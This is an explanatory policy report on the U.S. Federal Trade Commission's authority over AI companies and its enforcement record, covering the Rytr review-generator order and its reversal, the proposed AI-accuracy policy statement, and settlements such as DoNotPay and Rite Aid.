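# Criticisms and assessments of the Federal Trade Commission's record on AI

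## What powers does the FTC have over AI companies, and how has it used them?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which Congress created in 1914, protects consumers and competition in most of the United States economy. It describes itself as the only federal agency with both powers across such broad sectors. Up to five commissioners run it and vote on whether to sue, settle or open a study. Lina Khan chaired the commission from 2021 to January 2025. Andrew Ferguson, who opposed one of the agency's AI cases as a commissioner under Khan, has chaired it since.

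Congress has not given the FTC a general law on artificial intelligence, so the agency applies Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act (FTC Act), which bans unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce. Khan said that "there is no AI exemption from the laws on the books." The Congressional Research Service notes that the FTC relies on this ban for many actions where it lacks a more specific statute, including those over data privacy and cybersecurity. *FTC Rolls Out Targeted AI Enforcement*, an October 2024 client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the FTC's tools against AI companies as familiar ones that the agency has adapted in the absence of new regulation.

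Some narrower statutes also apply to AI products. For instance, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act restricts how online services, including chatbots, collect data from children under 13. Section 5 of the FTC Act exempts banks, federal credit unions, common carriers and airlines, among others. The FTC Act's definition of a corporation also covers only bodies that do business for their own profit or that of their members, which leaves out many charities.

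### Deception and unfairness

A practice violates Section 5 if it meets either of two separate tests, deception or unfairness.

In a memo on its legal powers, the FTC (2025) defines deception as a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances and that is material, meaning it matters to their choices. The FTC does not have to show that the company meant to mislead anyone. In its case against DoNotPay, for example, the agency alleged that the company sold a "robot lawyer" as a substitute for a human one without testing whether the chatbot's output was as good as a lawyer's.

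The unfairness test comes from Congress itself, which wrote it into the statute in 1994 as subsection 45(n). The FTC may call a practice unfair only if all of the following hold:

- The practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
- Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
- Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury.

If a store's facial-recognition system wrongly flags shoppers as thieves and guards throw them out, the injury is real. Shoppers who do not know about the system cannot avoid that injury, and a modest drop in theft may not make up for it. The FTC's complaint against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid alleged that the company had run such a system without reasonable safeguards.

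Congress also barred the FTC from using established public policy as the primary basis for finding a practice unfair, though the agency may treat it as evidence. The FTC therefore cannot find an AI product unfair only because it conflicts with a public goal, and must still find an injury and weigh it.

A deception claim depends on what a company tells its customers or leaves out, so the FTC has little basis for one against a developer that promises little about safety. An unfairness claim can be brought against a company that made no promises, but it requires more proof. Because unfairness includes conduct "likely to cause" harm, the FTC can act before anyone is harmed, but how much evidence of future harm it needs is open to dispute. The commissioners split on that point in 2024 over Rytr, an AI writing assistant that could generate product reviews.

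### Investigations and studies

The FTC investigates possible unfair or deceptive practices with civil investigative demands, which are compulsory, subpoena-like requests for documents or testimony issued before any lawsuit. News reports usually call them subpoenas, but according to the FTC's memo, the agency's consumer-protection bureau may not use ordinary subpoenas for this purpose. The difference matters somewhat in practice, because a civil investigative demand can require a company to write reports and answer questions as well as hand over existing papers, and the FTC can serve one on a company outside the United States. A recipient that objects may petition the commissioners to narrow or cancel the demand. If the recipient refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand.

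Such demands can be long. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported from one unnamed source that those the FTC sent to the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI in October 2026 ran to more than 50 pages each. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, by Cunningham, reports that an agency spokesperson confirmed that the FTC had sent them but declined further comment. The FTC ordinarily keeps its investigations confidential, with exceptions when the target has already disclosed the matter or when the commission decides that disclosure would serve the public interest. Any public list of AI investigations is therefore probably incomplete, and a company's appearance on one does not mean that the FTC has found a violation.

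The FTC can also order companies to provide information when it has no specific law-enforcement purpose. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it require written answers about a company's business, conduct and management for an inquiry known as a 6(b) study. A company that has not answered within thirty days of a notice of default owes a penalty for each further day. The commission may publish parts of what it learns when doing so would serve the public interest.

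Two of these studies concern AI. In January 2024 the FTC gave Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI 45 days to answer questions about partnerships between AI developers and cloud providers. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven providers of consumer chatbots to explain how they test for and limit harm to children and teenagers. The companies have reason to answer carefully even though a study is not an accusation, because the agency says findings from 6(b) orders can inform its later actions.

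### Complaints, settlements and rules

If the commissioners have "reason to believe" that a company is breaking the law, they can issue an administrative complaint or ask a federal district court for an injunction ordering the company to stop. An administrative law judge inside the agency hears the complaint first, and the commissioners decide any appeal. A company that loses can then take the case to a federal court of appeals, which must accept the commission's findings of fact if evidence supports them.

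Many companies instead settle through a consent order, which is binding but involves no court ruling on whether the company broke the law. The company accepts obligations without admitting liability and gives up its right to judicial review. The FTC publishes the proposed order, takes public comments, usually for thirty days, and then decides whether to make it final. In September 2024, the agency announced a group of five AI-related cases called Operation AI Comply. DoNotPay and Rytr had already agreed to proposed consent orders. The other three cases, against sellers of supposedly AI-powered online shops, went to federal courts, which temporarily halted the businesses and appointed receivers to run them.

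The FTC can settle a case with a consent order that imposes detailed duties on the company. DoNotPay, for example, may no longer claim without evidence that its service can substitute for a professional. FTC orders can also require a company to delete algorithms that it built from illegally collected data, a remedy that Morrison Foerster calls a significant part of the agency's AI strategy. But no judge tests the legal theory behind a settlement, so even a long series of consent orders can leave the outer limits of Section 5 uncertain. The commission can also reopen a final order and set it aside if the facts or law have changed or if it believes that the public interest requires this. It did so with the Rytr order in December 2025.

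The FTC can write a trade regulation rule against unfair or deceptive practices that are common across an industry. Section 18 of the FTC Act requires the agency to define the practice specifically, have reason to believe it is prevalent, and offer informal hearings with a limited right of cross-examination. These steps make rules slow to produce, but a company that knowingly violates a rule can face penalties for a first violation.

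A policy statement is easier to issue but has no such force, since it only explains how the agency reads existing law. In July 2026 the FTC (2026) proposed one on AI companies that distort their systems' outputs for undisclosed ideological ends. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) traces the proposal to an executive order on state AI laws.

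### Limits on money

The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first breach of Section 5. The statute provides for civil penalties only in particular situations:

- The company violates a final FTC order that already binds it, including a consent order.
- The company violates a trade regulation rule, and it knew, or the circumstances imply that it knew, that the rule prohibited the practice.
- The company does something that the FTC has already condemned in a contested case, possibly against somebody else, and has actual knowledge that the practice is unlawful.

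The FTC can fine a company for knowingly engaging in conduct that an earlier order against another company found unlawful, but Congress expressly excluded consent orders from this power. The DoNotPay settlement therefore gives the FTC no basis for fining another company that makes the same claims about its own robot lawyer.

The statute caps the penalty at $10,000 per violation, which rises each year with inflation. Each day of a continuing failure to obey an order counts as a separate violation. At the unadjusted figure, a company that ignored one provision of an order for a full year would owe at most $3.65 million. A penalty large enough to matter to a large AI developer therefore depends on how many violations a court counts, and a court can count a great many. Facebook's $5 billion penalty in 2019 followed alleged violations of a consent order it had accepted in 2012.

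The FTC's power to obtain refunds, which are separate from fines, narrowed in 2021. For decades the agency had gone directly to federal court under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which authorizes injunctions, and had persuaded judges to order repayment as well. In one such case, a district court ordered Scott Tucker, a payday lender, to pay $1.27 billion. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that award on April 22, 2021. According to the syllabus in Justia's *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021), the Court held that Section 13(b) does not authorize restitution or disgorgement (the surrender of unlawful gains). The Court reasoned that injunctions address ongoing or future conduct, while repayment addresses past conduct. It also noted that Section 19 of the Act provides for repayment under strict conditions, and thought it unlikely that Congress would have set those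 conditions if the FTC could avoid them by using Section 13(b).

The Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) describes the slower route that remains. To recover money for a first violation of Section 5, the FTC must complete an administrative case and obtain a final order. It must then bring a second case in federal court under Section 19 and prove that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. The FTC can often meet that standard for an outright scam, but may well not for a new AI product whose risks experts were still debating at its release. It can still seek money more quickly when a company has broken a rule, an existing order or certain other statutes, including the children's privacy law.

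Members of Congress introduced a bill in 2021 to restore the lost power, but the July 2025 revision of the FTC's memo still mentions only injunctions under Section 13(b). Companies can also agree to pay in a settlement, even if a court could not have ordered it. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalized its orders against Cox Media Group and two other firms, which will pay $930,000 in total over claims about an AI-powered marketing service called "Active Listening".

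### The record since 2023

All of the actions below came after the AMG ruling. The most recent actions involve the largest developers. *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the agency confirmed an investigation it had opened that summer. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the investigation extends to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

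| Date | Action |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | News reports reveal an FTC inquiry into OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT |
| December 2023 | Rite Aid settles and accepts a five-year ban on using facial recognition for security |
| January 2024 | The FTC opens a 6(b) study of AI partnerships and investments |
| September 2024 | The FTC announces the five cases of Operation AI Comply |
| September 2025 | The FTC opens a 6(b) study of chatbots and young users |
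| December 2025 | The FTC sets aside its consent order against Rytr |
| July 2026 | The FTC proposes a policy statement on AI accuracy |
| August 2026 | The FTC makes final its "Active Listening" orders |
| September 2026 | The FTC confirms its investigation of AI developers, as CBS News reported |
| October 2026 | The FTC sends civil investigative demands to Anthropic and OpenAI, as Curi reported |

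Critics disagree about what is wrong with this record. Some say the FTC has done too much, stretching Section 5 beyond what Congress wrote, first under Khan and then under Ferguson. Others say it has done too little, bringing few cases and obtaining small sums from a very large industry. Still others say consumer-protection law is the wrong tool for frontier AI (the most capable current models and the large-scale dangers that come with them), however well the agency uses it.

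## Has the FTC exceeded its authority?

Critics who say the FTC has exceeded its authority over AI point mainly to two episodes. Under Khan, the agency barred Rytr from selling a tool that wrote product reviews. Under Ferguson, it proposed to treat hidden ideological steering of AI systems as deception. In the DoNotPay case, by contrast, the FTC objected to specific claims a company had made about its own product.

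### The complaint against Rytr

Rytr's writing assistant had 43 templates for texts such as emails, blog posts and advertisements. According to the FTC's *Complaint* (2024), the "Testimonial & Review" template produced customer reviews from a few keywords. When one user typed only "this product" and "dog shampoo", the tool wrote a review in the voice of a delighted owner, adding that the dog now smelled better, shed less and had a shinier coat.

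Subscribers who paid $29 a month could generate unlimited reviews. According to Rytr's records, 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000. One produced over 83,000 reviews for various packing and moving services, and another produced over 39,200 in a single month for "replica" designer handbags and watches.

The FTC alleged that Rytr had supplied its users with the means and instrumentalities to deceive consumers, a theory under which a firm breaks Section 5 by equipping others to deceive. It also alleged that offering the tool was an unfair practice, because fake reviews mislead shoppers, who cannot tell them from real ones, and take sales from honest businesses. Both charges relied on the claim that the tool had "no or de minimis reasonable, legitimate use" ("de minimis" means negligible). The FTC did not accuse Rytr of lying to its own customers or identify any generated review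 that anyone had posted.

The commissioners approved the complaint 3 to 2, the National Law Review reported. The consent order barred Rytr from offering any service dedicated to or promoted for generating reviews or testimonials, but did not restrict the rest of the writing assistant.

Supporters thought the inference from the tool's design was sound. Consumer Reports (2024), for example, argued that customers would probably use the tool for "misleading and fraudulent reviews" and that the resulting injury was foreseeable. The software trade group SIIA, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the industry association TechNet asked the agency to drop the case, arguing that it made a company liable merely for offering a service that others could misuse.

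In letters to the commenters, the FTC (2024) replied that the number of reviews, and how little input each one needed, set Rytr's tool apart. It called the case "narrowly focused on the facts" and denied that every company offering review generation would break the law. The majority also rejected calls to go further from three consumer groups, which wanted Rytr to restrict prompts that users had clearly written for bulk generation, and from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which wanted the company to assess the impact of its AI services.

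### The dissents

Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, objected to the deception charge. He traced the means-and-instrumentalities theory to a 1922 Supreme Court case, *FTC v. Winsted Hosiery*, in which the Court held a company responsible for selling clothing with false wool labels to retailers, who knew the labels were false, even though only shoppers were deceived. In later cases, the FTC pursued suppliers of products with no honest purpose, such as punch boards for illegal lotteries, and suppliers of false marketing material that others passed on to consumers.

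Ferguson argued that Rytr's tool fitted neither pattern, since a customer could use it to draft an honest review. He wrote that if a possible unlawful use were enough, the makers of pencils, printers and word processors would be breaking the law too.

Ferguson thought a supplier could be liable even if its product had an honest use. In *Waltham Watch Co. v. FTC* (1963), a clockmaker licensed its trademark to a firm that used it to mislead buyers, and an appeals court held the clockmaker liable because it knew about the fraud and did nothing. For products with both lawful and unlawful uses, Ferguson would therefore require proof that the supplier knew, or had reason to know, that its customer would deceive people. He said he might have supported the complaint if the tool had no legitimate use, but he saw no evidence of that.

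The FTC had recently accepted a similar limit. When it wrote a rule against impersonating businesses and government agencies, commenters warned that its means-and-instrumentalities provision would cover unwitting suppliers. The agency removed the provision and in early 2024 proposed a narrower one, limited to suppliers that knew or had reason to know of the impersonation. The Rytr complaint, filed a few months later, had no such limit. This is good evidence for the charge that the FTC used enforcement in place of rules, because public comment had already led the agency to narrow the same theory.

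In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2024) disputed the unfairness charge, writing that the FTC had treated drafts as finished reviews. Rytr offered users up to three versions to compare, which suggests that it expected them to choose and edit. A draft could also improve an honest review. For example, a dog owner might read a line in the draft about shedding, remember that the shedding had got worse, and say so in the review. Holyoak thought the ban went too far even if Rytr had broken the law, because any harm came from users who misused a neutral tool.

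Holyoak insisted that the FTC needed proof of harm and could not speculate. But the statute requires only likely injury, so the agency did not strictly need evidence of a posted review. She conceded in a footnote that the high-volume drafts "seem likely to have been fake if used." No one could have used enough moving services to write 83,000 honest reviews, so the inference of fraud is strong for the heaviest users. It is much weaker for subscribers who generated one or two reviews, and the order took the tool away from them too.

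### The reversal

In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan that told the FTC to review its past orders and, where appropriate, seek to change or set aside any that unduly burdened AI innovation. In December 2025 Ferguson and Mark Meador, the only other commissioner, set the Rytr order aside. In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* (2025), they compared the complaint with three recognized uses of the means-and-instrumentalities theory:

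- **Deceptive marketing material.** A supplier can be liable for giving sellers false material that they then use on consumers. The commissioners found no allegation that Rytr itself had created any, only that its customers might have used the tool to do so.
- **An inherently deceptive product.** The commissioners found that this did not apply either, because the tool had a legitimate use in producing an editable first draft.
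- **Knowledge.** A supplier can be liable if it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use the product to violate Section 5. The FTC had cited the large numbers of reviews, but it had not alleged that Rytr knew of any unlawful use, or even that anybody had published the reviews.

The commissioners then rejected the unfairness charge. They wrote that the complaint contained too few facts to show that the tool caused substantial injury or was likely to. That alone defeated the charge, but they also found that the FTC had not shown that the harm outweighed the benefits. The agency had offered no evidence that the tool lacked legitimate uses. It had also said that the tool wrote detailed reviews quickly and with little effort, which the commissioners counted as a benefit. Because they found no violation, they concluded that the order burdened innovation without protecting anyone.

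The point about knowledge is the most persuasive part of this reasoning. Tens of thousands of reviews for replica handbags might well have given Rytr reason to know what some customers were doing, but the FTC never alleged this. The point about legitimate use is weaker. Ferguson and Meador wrote that the complaint acknowledged the tool's value for first drafts, yet the paragraph they cited mentions neither drafts nor editing. They also shortened the key claim to "no or de minimis legitimate use", omitting the word "reasonable", which matters because a tool can have some conceivable honest use without having a reasonable one.

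No court ruled on either decision, because Rytr settled in 2024 and consented to the reversal in 2025. Of the two commissioners who voided the order, Ferguson had dissented from it and Meador joined the commission after it was issued. The reversal is good evidence of how the current FTC reads Section 5, but a future majority could return to the earlier reading. Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement with AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026) interprets the reversal as a move away from the makers of such tools and toward the people who publish fake reviews.

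### Did the FTC chill innovation?

Critics also worry about the effect on companies that the FTC never sues. Holyoak argued that businesses follow settlements and may change their conduct for fear of being sued next, even when a court would probably have rejected the agency's theory. Kelley Drye's *Amidst AI Crackdown Hype, FTC Stakes Out Aggressive New Position* warned that the Rytr theory could reach any company that serves third parties, whether or not it uses AI. Ferguson wrote that "Congress has not given us the power to regulate AI" and thought that aggressive enforcement was premature while nobody understood the technology's potential.

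The FTC has also been criticized for its study of partnerships between cloud providers and AI developers, which led to a staff report in January 2025. Ferguson dissented from part of the report, and critics of Khan's approach regard its discussion of possible harm to competition as speculation. However, the report imposed no duties on the companies, so it is much weaker evidence of overreach than the Rytr order.

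The critics have predicted harm to innovation but have not measured it. Holyoak wrote that the Rytr complaint "will likely undermine innovation in the AI space." Neither dissent cites a survey of developers or a count of delayed or abandoned products, and neither does the set-aside order. The only withdrawn product Holyoak mentions is Rytr's own review tool. The lack of data does not rule out a chilling effect, since companies rarely announce the products they decide not to build, but it leaves the size of any such effect unknown.

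### The proposed statement on AI accuracy

Accusations of overreach continued after Khan's departure. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the FTC to explain within 90 days how Section 5 applies to state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs of AI models". The agency missed the deadline by almost four months, according to Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026). On July 1, 2026, Ferguson and the other remaining commissioner voted 2-0 to propose a policy statement on what they called the suppression of accuracy.

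Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) explains that the FTC quotes AI companies' own marketing to show that they promise the best answer possible within technical and resource limits. Consumers reasonably rely on that promise, the FTC argues, so a company deceives them if it secretly steers its system toward some other goal. For instance, a company might train a model to correct what the company believes are "historical injustices" in the facts. According to Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy*, the agency is concerned that people may pay for a product that does not work as advertised, or rely on answers that the company has deliberately made worse.

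PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) notes that the proposal does not cover hallucinations, the false answers that AI systems produce by mistake. The FTC also accepts that AI systems balance accuracy against goals such as brevity, and that users may ask for fiction. A company can avoid liability by disclosing its objectives, but the further the system departs from what users expect, the more prominent and persistent the disclosure must be.

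Under the FTC's proposal, complying with a state law is no defense. The agency singles out Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which it says "appears to coerce companies into altering the output" of their models for the state's ideological ends. It adds that federal law overrides conflicting state laws.

This claim about state law is the weakest part of the proposal. The digital-rights groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) point out that the revised Colorado act, which takes effect in January 2027, covers automated tools that influence decisions on matters such as jobs, housing and loans. It requires developers to provide documentation and companies that use the tools to notify the people affected. It also allocates fault for discrimination that state law already prohibits. None of these provisions requires a company to mislead anyone.

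A policy statement also cannot override a state law by itself. The groups cite *Comcast Corp. v. FCC* (2010), in which an appeals court threw out an order that the Federal Communications Commission had based on its own policy statement. The court did so because the agency could not tie the order to a power that Congress had granted.

Civil rights and consumer groups dispute the assumption that reducing bias makes AI less accurate. Odette Williamson of the National Consumer Law Center says in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* that removing bias makes systems "more accurate, not less." This is plausible for a hiring tool that has learned from an employer's past discrimination, because it will reject some qualified applicants. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organizations asked the FTC to withdraw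 the proposal.

### The First Amendment objections

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) also argue that the proposal violates the First Amendment. They start from how developers build chatbots. A model that has only learned patterns from text is not yet much use, so developers train it further on human judgments about which answers are better. There is no neutral version underneath that a company could restore, and the groups regard the developer's choices as a form of expression. They rely on several Supreme Court cases:

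- ***Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011).** The Court gave full First Amendment protection to video games, which are also interactive products that companies sell for profit.
- ***Moody v. NetChoice* (2024).** The Court held that social media platforms engage in protected expression when they choose which posts to show and how. It added that the government may not "un-bias" private speech that it considers unbalanced.
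- ***Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963).** The Court found that a state commission's informal threats could suppress speech unlawfully even without the force of law.
- ***Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985).** The Court allowed the government to require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information". The groups argue that a company's confession of ideological bias is neither.

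Fentonmiller (2026) also relies on *Brown* and *Moody* in *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, an article on the technology site Techdirt. Noble and Tsukayama (2026) object more simply, in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth."

None of these cases involved a chatbot, so a court would have to decide how closely a developer's choices resemble an editor's. The First Amendment does not protect false advertising, and the three groups accept that ordinary deception law may apply if a company advertises one thing while secretly designing its product to do another. They would also consider requiring companies to publish their system prompts, the standing instructions that shape a chatbot's answers, because that would disclose an existing text without forcing a company to characterize its own beliefs.

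The remaining dispute is about what AI companies have promised. Fentonmiller complains that the FTC has not identified "a single false advertisement or deceived consumer." The FTC does not have to find a consumer who was deceived, but it needs some basis for saying what consumers expect. The three groups found no survey or complaint data in the proposal. They also noticed that its footnotes quote quite different promises. xAI sells its chatbot Grok as "truth-seeking" and "unfiltered", while Anthropic describes Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure".

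Sayyed (2026), in comments for the think tank TechFreedom, agrees that the FTC can act against specific false claims about AI, but disputes that such varied marketing amounts to a single promise by the whole industry. This seems right. The FTC would have a much better case against an individual company that broke a specific promise.

The three groups suspect that the FTC would choose its targets based on their politics. They note that Grok at one point brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, and they know of no FTC action against xAI over such episodes. They also note that the administration has publicly attacked Anthropic as "woke". An investigation of xAI could have stayed confidential, but a vague standard makes selective enforcement easier whether or not there was one.

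ICLE, a law-and-economics research center, gives qualified support to the FTC's proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). It agrees that Section 5 generally covers AI providers but wants substantial changes before the FTC adopts the statement. The Federal Register still listed the statement as a proposal at the end of August 2026, and no final version appears to have followed.

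### How the two theories compare

The Rytr complaint had a firmer factual basis than the accuracy proposal, which rests on a general account of what consumers expect from a whole industry. In the Rytr complaint, the FTC could describe a specific tool, the text it produced and the subscribers who used it on an enormous scale. The agency could not identify a shopper who had read one of the tool's reviews, but it could reasonably infer harm to shoppers from the heaviest use.

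The accuracy proposal's legal starting point is more conventional than the Rytr complaint's, though. Deception cases usually target companies that mislead their own customers, and the FTC never accused Rytr of misleading anyone directly. Ferguson can therefore oppose the complaint and support the proposal without contradicting himself on that point.

He is harder to defend on the limits of the agency's power. In 2024 he warned that the Rytr theory threatened free speech because it penalized a product that helps people write. The 2026 accuracy proposal raises the same problem more directly because it concerns what AI systems write. The Rytr majority at least named a practical limit in its letters, the mass production of reviews from minimal input, although it did not write it into either charge. In the accuracy proposal, the FTC concedes that the line between bias and legitimate design "may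 be difficult to draw." But the proposal does not yet bind anyone, while the Rytr order bound a company for a year.

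## What did the FTC's enforcement change, and where did it fall short?

The FTC's AI cases imposed new legal duties on the companies charged. The cases' effects on other companies' behavior and on harm to consumers are largely unknown, because the FTC's complaints, orders and announcements list payments and obligations but don't measure these effects.

### What the orders required

Companies can pay far less than the sum announced in an FTC settlement. The FTC announced an $18 million judgment against Air AI, which sold business services with promises of large earnings, but required its operators to pay only $50,000, less than 0.3 percent, because they could not afford the rest. It also suspended part of the judgments against Ascend Ecom ($25 million) and FBA Machine ($15.7 million) because the defendants could not pay in full. The settlement with Ecommerce Empire Builders required its owner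 to hand over assets for refunds.

The companies in the table that made misleading claims about a working product owed less. *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence*, a Skadden (2026) client article, reports that accessiBe agreed to pay $1 million and that Workado paid nothing.

| Company | Allegation | Money | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rite Aid | Used facial recognition without safeguards, so staff wrongly accused shoppers | No payment announced | No facial recognition for security for five years; delete images and algorithms | Settled December 2023; last stores closed October 2025 |
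| DoNotPay | Claimed without evidence that its chatbot worked like a lawyer | $193,000 | Have evidence for claims; notify customers | Final January 2025; lasts at least 20 years |
| Ecommerce Empire Builders | Falsely promised profits from "AI-powered" online stores | Assets for refunds | Stop selling business opportunities | Court order, May 2025 |
| FBA Machine | Falsely guaranteed income from online stores | $15.7 million, partly suspended | Stop selling business opportunities | Court approved, July 2025 |
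| Ascend Ecom | Falsely promised income from AI-powered stores | $25 million, partly suspended | Stop selling business opportunities and coaching | Court approved, August 2025 |
| accessiBe | Overstated its AI tool's ability to make websites accessible | $1 million | Have evidence for compliance claims | Settled April 2025 |
| Workado | Overstated the accuracy of its AI-text detector | None | Have evidence for accuracy claims | Final August 2025 |
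| Air AI | Made false promises about earnings and refunds | $18 million, of which $50,000 payable | Stop selling business opportunities | Filed in court March 2026 |

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania (2025) issued the order against Ecommerce Empire Builders. Digital Policy Alert's *New Jersey District Court issued ruling in lawsuit against FBA Machine* and the legal database Midpage record the approval of the FBA Machine and Ascend orders. The FTC announced these settlements before collecting all the assets, so the announcements do not show how much money customers got back.

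The FTC set aside the Rytr order but does not appear to have set aside any of the eight orders. According to Skadden, the agency seems to have reopened and canceled a final order on its own initiative only one or two other times in two decades.

### DoNotPay from claim to remedy

DoNotPay charged $36 every two months for a service it called the world's first robot lawyer. According to the complaint in the FTC's *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc*, the company advertised that subscribers could sue anyone at the press of a button. Its website attributed a line of praise to the *Los Angeles Times* that came from a high-school student's opinion piece on a site where young people post their own writing.

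DoNotPay's service did much less than a lawyer would. A subscriber who wanted to sue for assault typed a short phrase about the incident. If the subscriber added questions or concerns, the chatbot gave an irrelevant reply about updating personal details. The service then produced a half-page letter containing the phrase, a demand for money and a warning that refusing to settle could be costly. The FTC alleged that nobody had trained the technology on a full and current body of law, and that the company had hired no lawyers to check its output.

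The FTC brought two deception charges against DoNotPay. The first was that the company lacked adequate evidence for its claim that the service worked like a human lawyer. The second was that it made specific false claims. For example, it said it could check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the customer's email address, and it advertised features that subscribers could not use.

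The FTC's order barred DoNotPay from making unsupported claims, required it to pay the equivalent of about 5,400 two-month subscriptions, and made it email customers who had joined between 2021 and 2023. The company must also send the FTC sworn compliance reports, and agency staff may pose as customers to check on it.

A binding order was probably necessary. In January 2022, DoNotPay's chief executive promised the State Bar of California that the company would stop using the robot-lawyer claim. In June 2023, the company told the Bar it had removed the phrase from its website and social media. The FTC still found the claim in the Apple and Google app stores that November. DoNotPay told Gizmodo that the case concerned "a few hundred customers some years ago" and services it had long since discontinued.

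### Orders to delete models

In the Rite Aid case, the FTC went beyond advertising and payments by requiring the company to delete the images it had collected for facial recognition and any algorithms developed from them. Rite Aid also had to tell third parties to do the same. Lawyers call deleting such algorithms "algorithmic disgorgement."

Winters (2024), in *FTC's Strong Rite Aid Enforcement Order Is a Warning to Companies*, explains the principle that a business should not keep profiting from models it built or improved with illegally obtained data. Deleting only the photographs would not prevent this, because a trained model keeps the patterns it learned from them. In another case, the FTC told the data broker X-Mode to destroy its location data and any products made from it, unless consumers consented or the company anonymized the data.

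Compliance with a deletion order is hard to check. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that Rite Aid had to confirm the deletion to the FTC in writing. The FTC also required the company's chief executive to certify compliance every year. Independent assessors had to examine the company's information security program, but the FTC's summary of the order mentions no outside check of the deletion. A false confirmation would violate the order, so Rite Aid had a strong reason to be honest. But the FTC could easily miss a copy on a supplier's server, whereas it can check DoNotPay's advertising by opening the company's website.

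The Rite Aid ban also had a limited practical effect. The FTC's complaint covered the company's use of facial recognition from 2012 to 2020, so the 2023 ban mainly stopped it from resuming that use. Rite Aid closed its last 89 stores less than two years after the settlement, according to Bacon (2025) in *Rite Aid closes all remaining stores after 63 years in business*.

### What privacy groups wanted

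The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) praised the Rite Aid order for requiring notice to shoppers, outside assessments and the deletion of data. Winters, then its senior counsel, added that Rite Aid was "not much of an outlier" and that comprehensive AI regulation was still a long way off.

EPIC also supported the DoNotPay settlement, but wanted the company to warn users about errors, explain in detail how its AI worked and collect less data. The Center for AI and Digital Policy wanted audits before release and throughout the product's life, and similar independent checks from the developer of DoNotPay's AI system. The FTC (2025) rejected these requests, replying that the order matched the allegations and that requiring evidence for claims was enough without mandatory tests or audits.

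This reply is convincing about advertising. The order covers implied claims as well as explicit ones, so DoNotPay would find it hard to promote a legal service without evidence that it worked. But the company can still sell an untested chatbot if it describes the product modestly enough. The audits would have addressed the quality of the legal help, but the FTC had charged DoNotPay only with deception. To justify the audits, the agency would probably have needed to charge unfairness and prove that bad documents had injured customers or were likely to.

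### Effects on other companies and consumers

Each order binds the company that signed it, its successors, and people who act with it. Other companies may also change their behavior, but measuring that would require something like comparing AI advertisements from before and after a case. The FTC published no such comparison with these settlements.

The later cases suggest that enforcement deterred only some sellers at best. In August 2023 the FTC sued the operators of Automators AI over promises of passive income from AI-powered online stores. The three store cases in Operation AI Comply followed in 2024. In 2025 the FTC obtained settlements with Click Profit, another seller that had falsely claimed to use advanced AI. Nobody knows how many more such schemes would have appeared without enforcement.

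The FTC's enforcement almost certainly helped some consumers. The court orders halting the three store businesses in Operation AI Comply presumably spared some people from paying tens of thousands of dollars for a store that would earn little. But the FTC acted late for many earlier customers. It sued Ascend and FBA Machine about three years after they began operating, and Air AI about two and a half years after the alleged deception began. By the FTC's estimate, Ascend alone took at least $25 million from consumers.

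### Inquiries with no known enforcement result

In March 2023 the Center for AI and Digital Policy asked the FTC to investigate OpenAI and halt further commercial releases of its GPT models. That July, news emerged that the FTC had sent OpenAI a civil investigative demand. According to Frankfurt Kurnit, the FTC asked for OpenAI's advertising and any research into how well consumers understood its products. It also asked how the company handled false statements about real people, and about a bug that had exposed some users' chat titles and payment information.

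The complaint may have contributed to the inquiry, but the FTC could have investigated without it. No public charge or settlement appears to have followed. The agency may have found no violation, or it may have pursued some of its questions in the broader investigation that CBS News reported in 2026. Such inquiries are usually confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether a case was weak or the agency neglected it.

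The September 2025 study of chatbots and young users has also led to no known enforcement. The FTC asked Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI how they profit from user engagement, approve chatbot characters and enforce age limits. Ashley Gold commented in Axios' *OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI face chatbot scrutiny from FTC* that not much might change unless the agency acted against a specific company. The FTC does not appear to have published a report on the study in the almost fifteen months since it began. By comparison, the FTC (2025) issued a staff report on AI partnerships about a year after it started studying them.

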